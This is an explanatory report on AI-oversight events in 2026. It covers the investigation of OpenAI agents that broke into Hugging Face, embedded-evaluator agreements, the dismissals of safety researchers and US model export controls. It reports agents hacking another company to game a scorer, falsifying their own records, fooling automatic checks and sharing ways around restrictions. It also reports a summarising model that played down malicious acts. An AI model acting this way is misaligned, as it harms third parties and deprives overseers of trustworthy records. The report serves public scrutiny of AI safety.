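The original plan was for two days on site. The team started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning. It asked for more and got about 200 others, but the full contents of the main message board, some 1.2 million entries, arrived only late on the last day. The first draft said the team could not draw confident conclusions.

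OpenAI invited the team back for 5 and 6 August. To find out how much it was missing, the team picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and only three of those came from agents in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the data covered roughly 30% of agent activity.

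The company then assembled a much fuller set of transcripts and invited the team back for 15 and 16 August. This brought the total to about 1,300, of which the initial 80 were around 6%. The same tracing method now found the responsible agent for 99 of 100 messages.

The extra visits changed the findings as well as the confidence in them. The team learned only on its third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own records, in at least 96 transcripts. An investigation that ended after the agreed two days would have missed this. The falsifications it found were small experiments and easy to spot, but they matter a great deal for anyone who hopes to supervise agents by reading those records. OpenAI deserves credit for extending the work when it had no obligation to, but an investigator with a right to the data would not have had to rely on an invitation.

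#### The missing model and the free computing

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release. The team could not query the model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a defensible precaution with a model that had just broken into another company. As a result, the team could read what the agents had done but could not run them again with different instructions to see what would change.

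Most of the transcripts were far too long to read in six days, so the team relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them. This OpenAI model had also supplied the other 5% or so of the attackers. The team found that it often sided with the agent whose transcript it was reading and played down malicious acts. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

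METR took no fee, as usual, but it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models, or roughly $67,000 for each day on site. OpenAI also increased tenfold the amount of text the team could process per minute. The team needed this help to get through the material, but it meant that the company under investigation had supplied the evidence, the tool for analysing it and the computing to run the tool.

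#### What OpenAI could remove

The team had the right to describe the general scope and terms of its work. Beyond that, OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public, which covered nearly everything the team had learned. The private version of the report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, and the team paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some context about how the research model had been trained and used.

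| | Frontier Risk Report | Review of Anthropic's risk report | Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the developer block publication? | No, but it could withdraw silently beforehand | Yes | The published terms mention no general veto |
| What could it remove? | Any unpublished information about itself | Sensitive information | Any unpublished information |
| How would readers know? | METR noted redactions it judged highly relevant | METR could say if there were any; there were none | A statement at the top, and notes where the two sides agreed on wording |

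OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and the team changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. The team wrote in a footnote that it knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future accidents, and that this had affected its decisions about drafting and redaction. It stood by its substantive claims.

### Was the investigation independent?

Critics thought no other industry would have called the investigation independent. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed the questions, selected the early evidence and could remove most of what the investigators found. The investigators hoped to return after the next accident, but their return would depend on OpenAI's goodwill. The company could meanwhile tell the public that outsiders had investigated. Some critics wanted a body like the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates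 plane crashes without needing an airline's permission. Several praised the investigators and criticised OpenAI's terms.

The footnote is the best support for this argument, because in it the investigators say that concern for future access affected the text. Outsiders can't tell how much, since they haven't seen the earlier drafts. The critics' case is weaker if they mean that OpenAI dictated the findings, because the 91-page report describes its limitations at length and includes much that a company protecting its image would have preferred to leave out.

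The best case for the investigation comes from comparing its report with the one OpenAI published alone, as Forlini (2026) does in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI's report has 37 pages, almost all text, but includes no examples of the messages the agents sent and omits the prompt its staff gave them. The outside report doesn't print the prompt either, but it explains that staff told the agents to use only one specified weakness and said they would fail if they used another method. This makes it harder to blame the attack on a careless order to succeed by any means.

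In the outside report, Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. OpenAI had not installed the check they were trying to defeat. News stories had said that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test, but they had already worked out how to produce the answers, so hiding them better would not have prevented the attack.

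A detailed public account also lets readers check how others report it. Common Dreams, for example, wrote that the agents took steps to hide their behaviour from OpenAI's human workers. According to the investigators, the agents worked hard to fool automatic checks but seldom seemed to try to deceive people, though the investigators could not rule out that their searches had missed stronger cases.

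The public had to rely on OpenAI, however, for an account of the company's own failings. OpenAI said in its report that it did not learn of the breach until a week after it happened, and that its monitoring had failed to alert the staff running the test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI got in touch the next day as a worried customer, before it discovered that its own agents were to blame. These admissions are more embarrassing than anything in the outside report, which is some evidence that OpenAI was candid. But METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to confirm it, so no independent investigator had verified these admissions.

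OpenAI was not legally required to make so much public, and it let the researchers in voluntarily, as Platformer pointed out. The realistic alternative in August 2026 was therefore a company report with no outside investigation. The investigation was a clear gain over that, though a small one by the standard of plane crash investigations. The investigators and their critics largely agreed that future inquiries should go further.

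### What an evaluator stands to lose

The following calculation, which uses invented numbers, shows why dependence on access could keep evaluators from publishing a finding even if no developer ever makes a threat.

Suppose an evaluator has an unfavourable finding, and publishing it is worth D, including its value as a warning. Access to the developer is worth A each year. If the evaluator publishes, the developer will, with probability p, end access permanently from next year. The evaluator values a benefit next year at δ times its worth now, where δ is between 0 and 1.

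Losing access would then cost A next year, which is worth δA today, and A the year after, which is worth δ²A, and so on. These losses add up to δA/(1 − δ). Since they occur only with probability p, the evaluator publishes if

D > pδA/(1 − δ)

With A = 1 and δ = 0.9, permanently losing access means forgoing 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on, which adds up to 9. If the evaluator thinks there is an even chance of losing access (p = 0.5), it publishes only findings worth more than 4.5. If the chance is one in ten (p = 0.1), the threshold falls to 0.9. The evaluator therefore publishes a finding worth 3 when p = 0.1 but not when p = 0.5. It withholds that finding whenever p is at least one in three.

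The problem is worse the more an evaluator cares about the future. One that cares much less, with δ = 0.5, loses only 1 if its access ends, so even with p = 0.5 it publishes anything worth more than 0.5. The evaluator most tempted to stay quiet is the one that plans to watch the developer for many years, as the public would want. Its motive need not be selfish, because much of the value of access may lie in the warnings it hopes to give later.

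The calculation also suggests that evaluators would leave out minor findings first, because serious ones are more likely to clear the threshold. METR's disclosures fit this pattern, since it published its main conclusions about rogue deployments and about Anthropic's survey but says it left out some unflattering claims of little relevance. This is weak evidence, though, because a careful evaluator with no fear of losing access might leave out many of the same claims.

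The largest factor the model leaves out is reputation. An evaluator known to have withheld a finding would lose the credibility that makes it useful to developers and the public. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the withheld finding is discovered, and that the evaluator would then lose credibility worth 6. Staying quiet then carries an expected loss of 0.3 × 6 = 1.8. Adding this to the finding's own value of 3 gives 4.8, which is above the threshold of 4.5, so the evaluator publishes even with a 50% chance of losing access.

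Developers also have reputations to protect. If a company shut out an evaluator just after a critical report, people would be more inclined to believe the report, and this should lower p. The effect is stronger if the public knows that the evaluator was there, which is another reason to object to silent exits. But other developers may watch how an evaluator treats the first one. If a harsh report about OpenAI made Google and Meta less willing to let any evaluator in, the loss would be larger than A and would fall partly on other evaluators. The Hugging Face investigators had this worry.

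The model also treats publication as all or nothing. In practice, an evaluator can soften a sentence, accept a redaction or agree not to study a question. Each is easier than suppressing a finding, and outsiders are less likely to notice it.

People without access have none to lose, so A is zero and they can publish any finding of value. In late August 2026 Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd searched the open web for signs of unauthorised activity by AI agents. They found more than 15,000 edits on a German-language site for programmers, where OpenAI's agents had been sharing ways to cheat on tasks and get round the company's restrictions. The activity dated from May, before the period that OpenAI had let METR and Redwood investigate. OpenAI had known about it for weeks without disclosing it, according to a Reuters report summarised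 by The Next Web. Von Arx and Byrd needed no approval to publish, but they could find only what the agents had left in public view.

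## September to December 2026: evaluators inside the companies and the dismissals at OpenAI

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as staff. He made the promise in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his essay calling for a slowdown, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said that day that his company would follow. The promises seemed to give evaluators a standing right of entry, whereas investigators of the Hugging Face attack that summer had relied on repeated invitations from OpenAI.

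Amodei argued that outsiders could verify whether developers follow the safety practices they announce. Elon Musk and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, also expressed support, though Nadella warned against leaving oversight to a handful of organisations. At the end of the month Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House accord that committed them to independent evaluation. It did not commit them to giving evaluators the kind of access employees have, so Amodei and Altman had gone further than their competitors.

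Embedded assessments had few precedents. In March a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several weaknesses the company did not know about. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer in their September paper on the subject, and the Hugging Face investigation the second.

### Anthropic pays a consultancy

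Six days after the essay, Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting company Accenture. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards and assess the models' alignment. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. That averages at least $200 million a year from each, whereas METR had needed six months to raise commitments of $71 million.

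Anthropic pays Accenture for the work. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic cited the urgency of the task as the reason and said the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. It also acknowledged that nobody had yet settled what embedded evaluators should see, how they should report or who should fund them.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what would make embedded evaluators "meaningfully independent". They wrote that, at a minimum, frontier developers should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that its pay should not depend on its findings. Accenture can meet the condition on pay by charging a fixed fee. The condition on other business is harder to meet, because Accenture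 earns money by helping companies and governments deploy AI. A finding that frightened those customers could hurt Accenture as well as Anthropic. But Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, whereas a small firm with one big customer might not survive losing it.

### The agreement with METR

METR was willing to use its own funding, but its talks with the developers were difficult. In mid-October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. On 14 October METR published a proposal asking developers to allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about any redactions or limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that the company had recently become more open.

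The main terms appear in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, and in UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises TechCrunch:

- Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessment teams.
- Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.
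- METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.
- Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories.
- METR can publicly dispute a redaction, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

These are much better terms than METR had a year earlier, when it had to submit its summary of the gpt-oss review to OpenAI for approval. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators would see the information and give the public their evidence and reasoning.

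Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. The daily work is similar, but a bank cannot choose or remove its examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR and no law requires it to keep METR there. A team of six is also small for a company with about 5,600 staff, a figure implied by the July count of petition signatories.

METR is the only evaluator with this degree of access. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in this tier for now. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can contest.

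The exclusion of model architecture is the most important gap. A model's architecture is the design of its network, including how its parts connect and pass information. Anthropic says this information has a high risk of leaking, and a competitor who learned of a better design could copy it. But the design also affects how easily people can supervise a model. Overseers read a model's reasoning text for signs of bad intentions, and a different design might do more of the reasoning in internal numbers that nobody can read. METR can study the reasoning text of the models it tests, but under these terms it might not learn of Anthropic's plans for a model that would write much less of it.

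### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A conflict at OpenAI also centred on who may know about designs that hide a model's reasoning. Around the start of October, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The fullest account of what led to the dismissals is a Wall Street Journal reconstruction, which Hindustan Times ran as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

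In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper arguing that developers should preserve the written reasoning of their models because it offers a rare view of how AI agents make decisions. Wang was a co-author, as were leaders from OpenAI and three other developers. By the summer of 2026, people at several companies were discussing models that would reason for longer and write down fewer steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, responded with a proposal asking companies not to build such models. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel whose members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

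By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he then sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

Korbak was meanwhile OpenAI's main technical contact for the outsiders investigating the Hugging Face attack, who included Greenblatt. Mia Glaese, the vice president for research and safety, wanted to keep them from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. Korbak argued internally that METR would not get enough access. He exchanged messages with Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

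On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". Within weeks OpenAI told staff it was investigating the leak. Security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' chats with him. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages to disappear. A week later OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

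#### OpenAI's account

OpenAI says that the three broke clear rules on sensitive information and that it would have dismissed them whatever their views. Its first statement said that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October its research leaders added that the investigation had found a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described in public. They also said that OpenAI has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that it forgives mistakes made in good faith. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reprints their statement. The company declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private. A spokeswoman later told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason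 for the dismissals.

A developer has good reason to enforce such rules, because it could not safely let in outside researchers if staff could decide for themselves which secrets to share with them. OpenAI can also point out that all three had criticised the industry openly while they worked at the company. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Balesni had written that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans, and Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so.

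#### The researchers' account

The three say that they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company and that OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. Korbak wrote that a manager told him only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said that in his exit call OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He called the dismissals "pretextual", and Korbak believes the real reason was his own warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

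Wang's case differs from the others. She says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, but it had not done so. She says that in September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once.

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they denied being the source for The Information's story and said they had coordinated with board members and executives on their outside contacts. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise on embedded evaluators, preserve the means of monitoring its models and keep letting its safety researchers talk openly with outsiders.

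#### What is agreed and what is not

Neither side disputes that the three were in contact with outside safety researchers, that this contact was part of Korbak's job, or that some of them used disappearing messages. OpenAI has also endorsed the letter's recommendations. The two sides disagree about whether any of the three revealed confidential information and whether OpenAI would have dismissed less troublesome colleagues for the same conduct.

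OpenAI has not published evidence for the additional breach it mentioned, and the researchers have no direct evidence of the company's motives. Because the messages were set to disappear, no one can prove from the phones alone that nothing leaked, but Korbak says that the setting is basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, denies passing confidential information to The Information. OpenAI's reason for dismissing Wang is especially unclear, since the spokeswoman said that the company had no problem with the access to the email itself. Both accounts could be partly true, because an employer can dismiss someone for breaking a real rule that it would have overlooked in an employee it found easier to work with.

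#### The effect on colleagues

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside organisations and to raise safety concerns. His account is plausible but second-hand, and he is in a dispute with the company. OpenAI replied in its statement that many of its researchers already work productively with outside safety groups. Mowshowitz observed that OpenAI's current staff had not commented publicly, which could equally reflect fear or respect for a confidential personnel matter. No staff survey or count of internal complaints before and after the dismissals has become public.

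Even if OpenAI's decision was justified, employees who know that colleagues lost their jobs over contact with METR, but not which contact was wrong, could decide that the only safe course is to avoid METR. Korbak has asked companies for clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. Anthropic's agreement partly provides these by telling staff to share information freely except in a few listed categories.

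### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: the evaluators Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Each agreement has its own terms, which Mowshowitz sets out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

Apollo has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether the safeguards would detect it. It will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

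METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, training in which a model is rewarded for successful attempts. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a much broader survey. The two organisations have agreed in principle on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled its scope.

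Transluce has six weeks to judge how good OpenAI's alignment tests are. It cannot publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI. A second assessment of about eight weeks, with broader access, is to follow in early 2027.

Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. OpenAI describes those researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's findings, though Goodfire will also publish some of them.

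These terms give Apollo's assessors far less freedom to talk to staff than an employee has. They may speak freely only to people OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else at the company approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. They can publish what they learn from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, but they can report that OpenAI refused to confirm it.

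A company could defend the last rule as protection against gossip, since an employee may be misinformed or have a grudge. The approval list is harder to defend, because an engineer who wants to tell Apollo about a neglected danger would have to let the company know about the conversation, weeks after three colleagues lost their jobs over outside contacts. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list.

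Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale, who had helped find the agents' messages on a German website in August, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack. She told NPR that interviews with staff help evaluators find out what they are missing (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Balesni said that in his last week at OpenAI he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, and had asked colleagues why they had to do this after Altman's public commitment.

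OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI cited its commitments under the White House accord in its announcement. The agreements may well satisfy the accord, but they fall short of what Altman promised in September. They still give outsiders access to unreleased models and training records that no law required OpenAI to share.

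### Measuring the agreements against a design

Charnock and colleagues break the design of an embedded assessment into seven questions and recommend an answer to each. Their paper appeared before either company had published its terms, so the terms can be compared against recommendations that were not written with them in mind.

| Question | Recommendation | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI's four agreements |
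|---|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on those agents, and model alignment | Risks, incidents and safety practices in general | A separate, fixed subject for each assessor, mostly alignment and safeguards |
| How do they get information? | Access equal to that of staff doing similar work, with reasons for any refusal | Close to this, except for three excluded categories | Selected models, records and staff |
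| How long does it last? | Continuously | Amodei promised an ongoing arrangement | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| When does it take place? | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents | Ongoing; no reported right to investigate after an incident | At agreed times; no reported right to investigate after an incident |
| What terms govern it? | Access, security, independence and legal protection, all settled beforehand | Access and publication rights settled | Settled separately for each assessor; METR's second assessment still open |
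| What does the public learn? | Detailed reports at least every quarter, with narrow redactions | No veto and narrow redactions; no reported timetable | Reports after redaction; nothing from Transluce on internal-only models |
| Where do serious concerns go? | To a named senior employee, then to the board or a similar body | No reported procedure | No reported procedure |

Anthropic's agreement comes close to the recommendations on access and redaction, and departs from them mainly by excluding architecture. Charnock and colleagues would let a developer refuse a request for a specific reason, which it should share with the evaluator, whereas Anthropic rules out the whole category before METR makes any request. OpenAI's agreements fall short on access and duration, but Apollo's terms match one important recommendation, that a developer should not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

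A fixed timetable would make it harder to persuade an evaluator to delay publication, and if a report is due every quarter, a missing one is itself a warning. The escalation procedure would cover problems found between reports. For example, if METR discovered in the second week of a quarter that agents could switch off their own monitoring, and the team responsible disagreed that it was urgent, Charnock and colleagues would have METR take the matter to a senior employee accountable for safety. If that failed, METR would go to a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust or OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. The developer would also publish its response to each set of recommendations and report on its progress. In time, Charnock and colleagues want a government body to receive the most serious unresolved concerns.

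Charnock and colleagues list difficulties that explain some of the companies' caution. Evaluators could reveal secrets unrelated to their work, and their findings could expose the developer to lawsuits. Charnock and colleagues suggest physically separating evaluators from unrelated work, limiting what they can take away, and making them wait before they join a competitor. These measures protect secrets by controlling evaluators' conduct, so the developer has less need to restrict the subjects they can study.

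### Whether embedded evaluators serve the developer

Kalkar and colleagues object to the whole approach. They argue that as evaluation on the developers' terms becomes normal, people will come to see it as something done for developers. A hospital that wants to use a model to sort patients needs to know how it performs with that hospital's records, staff and patients. Six researchers studying Anthropic's internal agents at its offices cannot tell the hospital that. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to assess particular uses of AI, and to serve the organisations and people affected by those uses as well as the companies that train the models.

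Supporters of embedding can answer that the two kinds of evaluation look for different dangers. No test in a hospital would have revealed that OpenAI's agents were exchanging messages about how to cheat. The objection is strongest as a warning about money and attention, because the few people who can do this work cannot be in both places, and Anthropic and Accenture plan to spend billions on one of them. (Kalkar and her co-authors work for organisations concerned with independent evaluation, so they have some stake in where the money goes.)

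Evaluation that benefits the developer can also make the public safer, as when METR finds a hole in Anthropic's monitoring and Anthropic repairs it. A better test than whether the developer benefits is whether evaluators can pursue questions the developer would rather avoid. Goodfire's agreement does poorly on this test because Goodfire's main task is to help OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. He also notes that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, although such checks were the purpose Amodei had given for embedding evaluators.

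Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) goes further and argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on much of what assessors study or let it dictate different terms to each assessor. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI. By the article's standard, METR's work at Anthropic is not fully independent either, because Anthropic decides which evaluators to admit and in which tier. The standard is a reasonable goal, but meeting it would require a law, because any voluntary agreement needs the developer's consent.

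### What the companies removed

Two assessments published that autumn show how much depends on the right to redact. Both began before the new agreements and followed older terms.

On 22 October METR and Redwood Research published the results of a pilot at OpenAI. One researcher from each organisation had spent three weeks testing the company's system for monitoring its own agents, and they had found several new weaknesses. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters story, describes the terms. The researchers had extensive access to internal code and documents and could talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI accompanied them on site and its devices never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive information.

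METR and Redwood had also given up the right to disclose redactions independently, which they had held in some earlier work. They said they expected more transparency in future. This condition was serious because readers need to know that something important is missing in order to discount the conclusions. METR did tell the public that OpenAI had removed some findings, but readers could not judge how much those findings mattered.

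OpenAI's best argument for secrecy is that a full account of how to evade a monitoring system would help people evade it. That argument is less convincing once the company has repaired the weaknesses, and OpenAI said it had repaired all those affecting the safeguards in use. But METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs, so the public had to take OpenAI's word both that the weaknesses were gone and that the details were still too sensitive to publish. Reuters also reported that AI companies worry about evaluators taking proprietary information to rivals.

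#### The acceleration assessment

The second case was METR's study, from 12 August to 29 October, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR interviewed staff and saw data on training, computing power and the test scores of unreleased models. It concluded in its report of 5 November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range for the true figure as 1.3 to 3 times.

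METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it was very unsure of this figure. On a simple reading, if progress has doubled, AI accounts for 0.8 of the additional 1.0, and Anthropic would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before without it. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 times, but METR calculated 1.9 on the company's own index because it included models that the public had not seen. METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, an Associated Press story.

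Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk freely. It could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. In its explanation, which uncutnews.ch reprinted in German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR acknowledged that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgment far more than is ideal for a question of this importance.

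This reliance matters more because the evidence was ambiguous. METR wrote that much of the hidden material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to fit it together. METR's forecast was its least certain conclusion and is the hardest for readers to check. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it said that it was not confident in this conclusion and that its understanding had changed several times during the assessment. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of those obstacles.

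Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended the decision in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what drives the acceleration are commercially sensitive and could serve as "a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the risks that worry METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, though it was still weighing the costs and benefits. He also stressed that METR had been completely free to form its own conclusions and that this project was separate from the new embedded evaluators.

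McCandlish's safety argument is serious, because a report warning of a race would partly defeat its purpose if it also helped competitors speed up. But the commercial argument leads to the same redactions, so outsiders cannot tell which was the reason for any particular redaction. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Investors might welcome news of rapid progress that alarmed legislators, so it is not obvious which details the company would have preferred to hide.

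There is some reason to trust METR's reading of the evidence. Mowshowitz reports that its team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Conclusions drawn from secret data are more convincing when the people drawing them had expected something else. But these conclusions still rest on one organisation's judgment. A second team with the same access could say publicly whether it had reached the same conclusions, without revealing anything more to competitors about how Anthropic achieved the speed-up.

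## June to December 2026: Washington claims first access to new models

Embedded assessments depended on agreements between developers and evaluators. State institutes had worked on a similar basis since 2023, asking developers for models and often getting them. In June 2026 the US government began to decide who could use the most capable American models, and by September it had asked two developers to withhold new models from British testers. UK AISI's access now depended on relations between the British and US governments as well as on its relations with the companies.

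### The June export restrictions

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic cut off every customer to be sure of complying. The two models share underlying technology, but Anthropic built Fable for the public and gives Mythos, which has fewer restrictions, to selected partners.

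The order relied on export controls, which the United States had until then applied to AI chips and other hardware. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first major use of these laws against AI models themselves. The government did not explain its concern in detail, but Anthropic understood that officials believed they had learned of a way to bypass the safeguards. A ban on "any foreign national" would also shut out staff at allied governments' institutes, including UK AISI.

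The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations, and on 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on both models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on releasing these and future models. His department kept the right to require export licences again if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*.

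OpenAI faced a milder restriction. At the government's request, it first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of vetted partners, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Sam Altman said that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." A government can evaluate a model before deployment without deciding who gets it, since the evaluation only produces information, which the government may or may not act on. In June the government decided who could get Anthropic's models without telling the company exactly what was wrong.

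The episode also gave developers a strong reason to grant requests from Washington. CAISI's agreements of May 2026 were voluntary, but a month later the government cut off all users from Anthropic's best models in a single day.

### Mythos 5.1 and the request to wait

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners on 1 September, without letting UK AISI test it first. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* called this the first time Anthropic had left the institute out, although Politico reported in 2024 that Anthropic had also done so with Claude 3. The article, which relays Financial Times reporting, adds that similar American organisations got access and that British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among US technology companies.

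Three weeks later, on 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Sean Cairncross, who heads that office, was among the officials who had told CAISI to stop publishing.

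A senior American official gave Politico two reasons for going first, and they would justify different rules. The first was that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were safe before partners received the models. That would support a short wait for models that are unusually good at hacking. The second was "because they're American companies", and the official described going first as White House policy for every new frontier model. This second reason puts no limit on how long partners wait, and it applies equally to models that pose no special danger.

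Even the security reason is weaker for UK AISI than for an ordinary customer. British testers agreed in 2023 to work through an interface without holding a model's weights, so a test gives thieves little new to steal. American officials could still worry that a foreign government, even a friendly one, might learn of a vulnerability in American systems before they fixed it.

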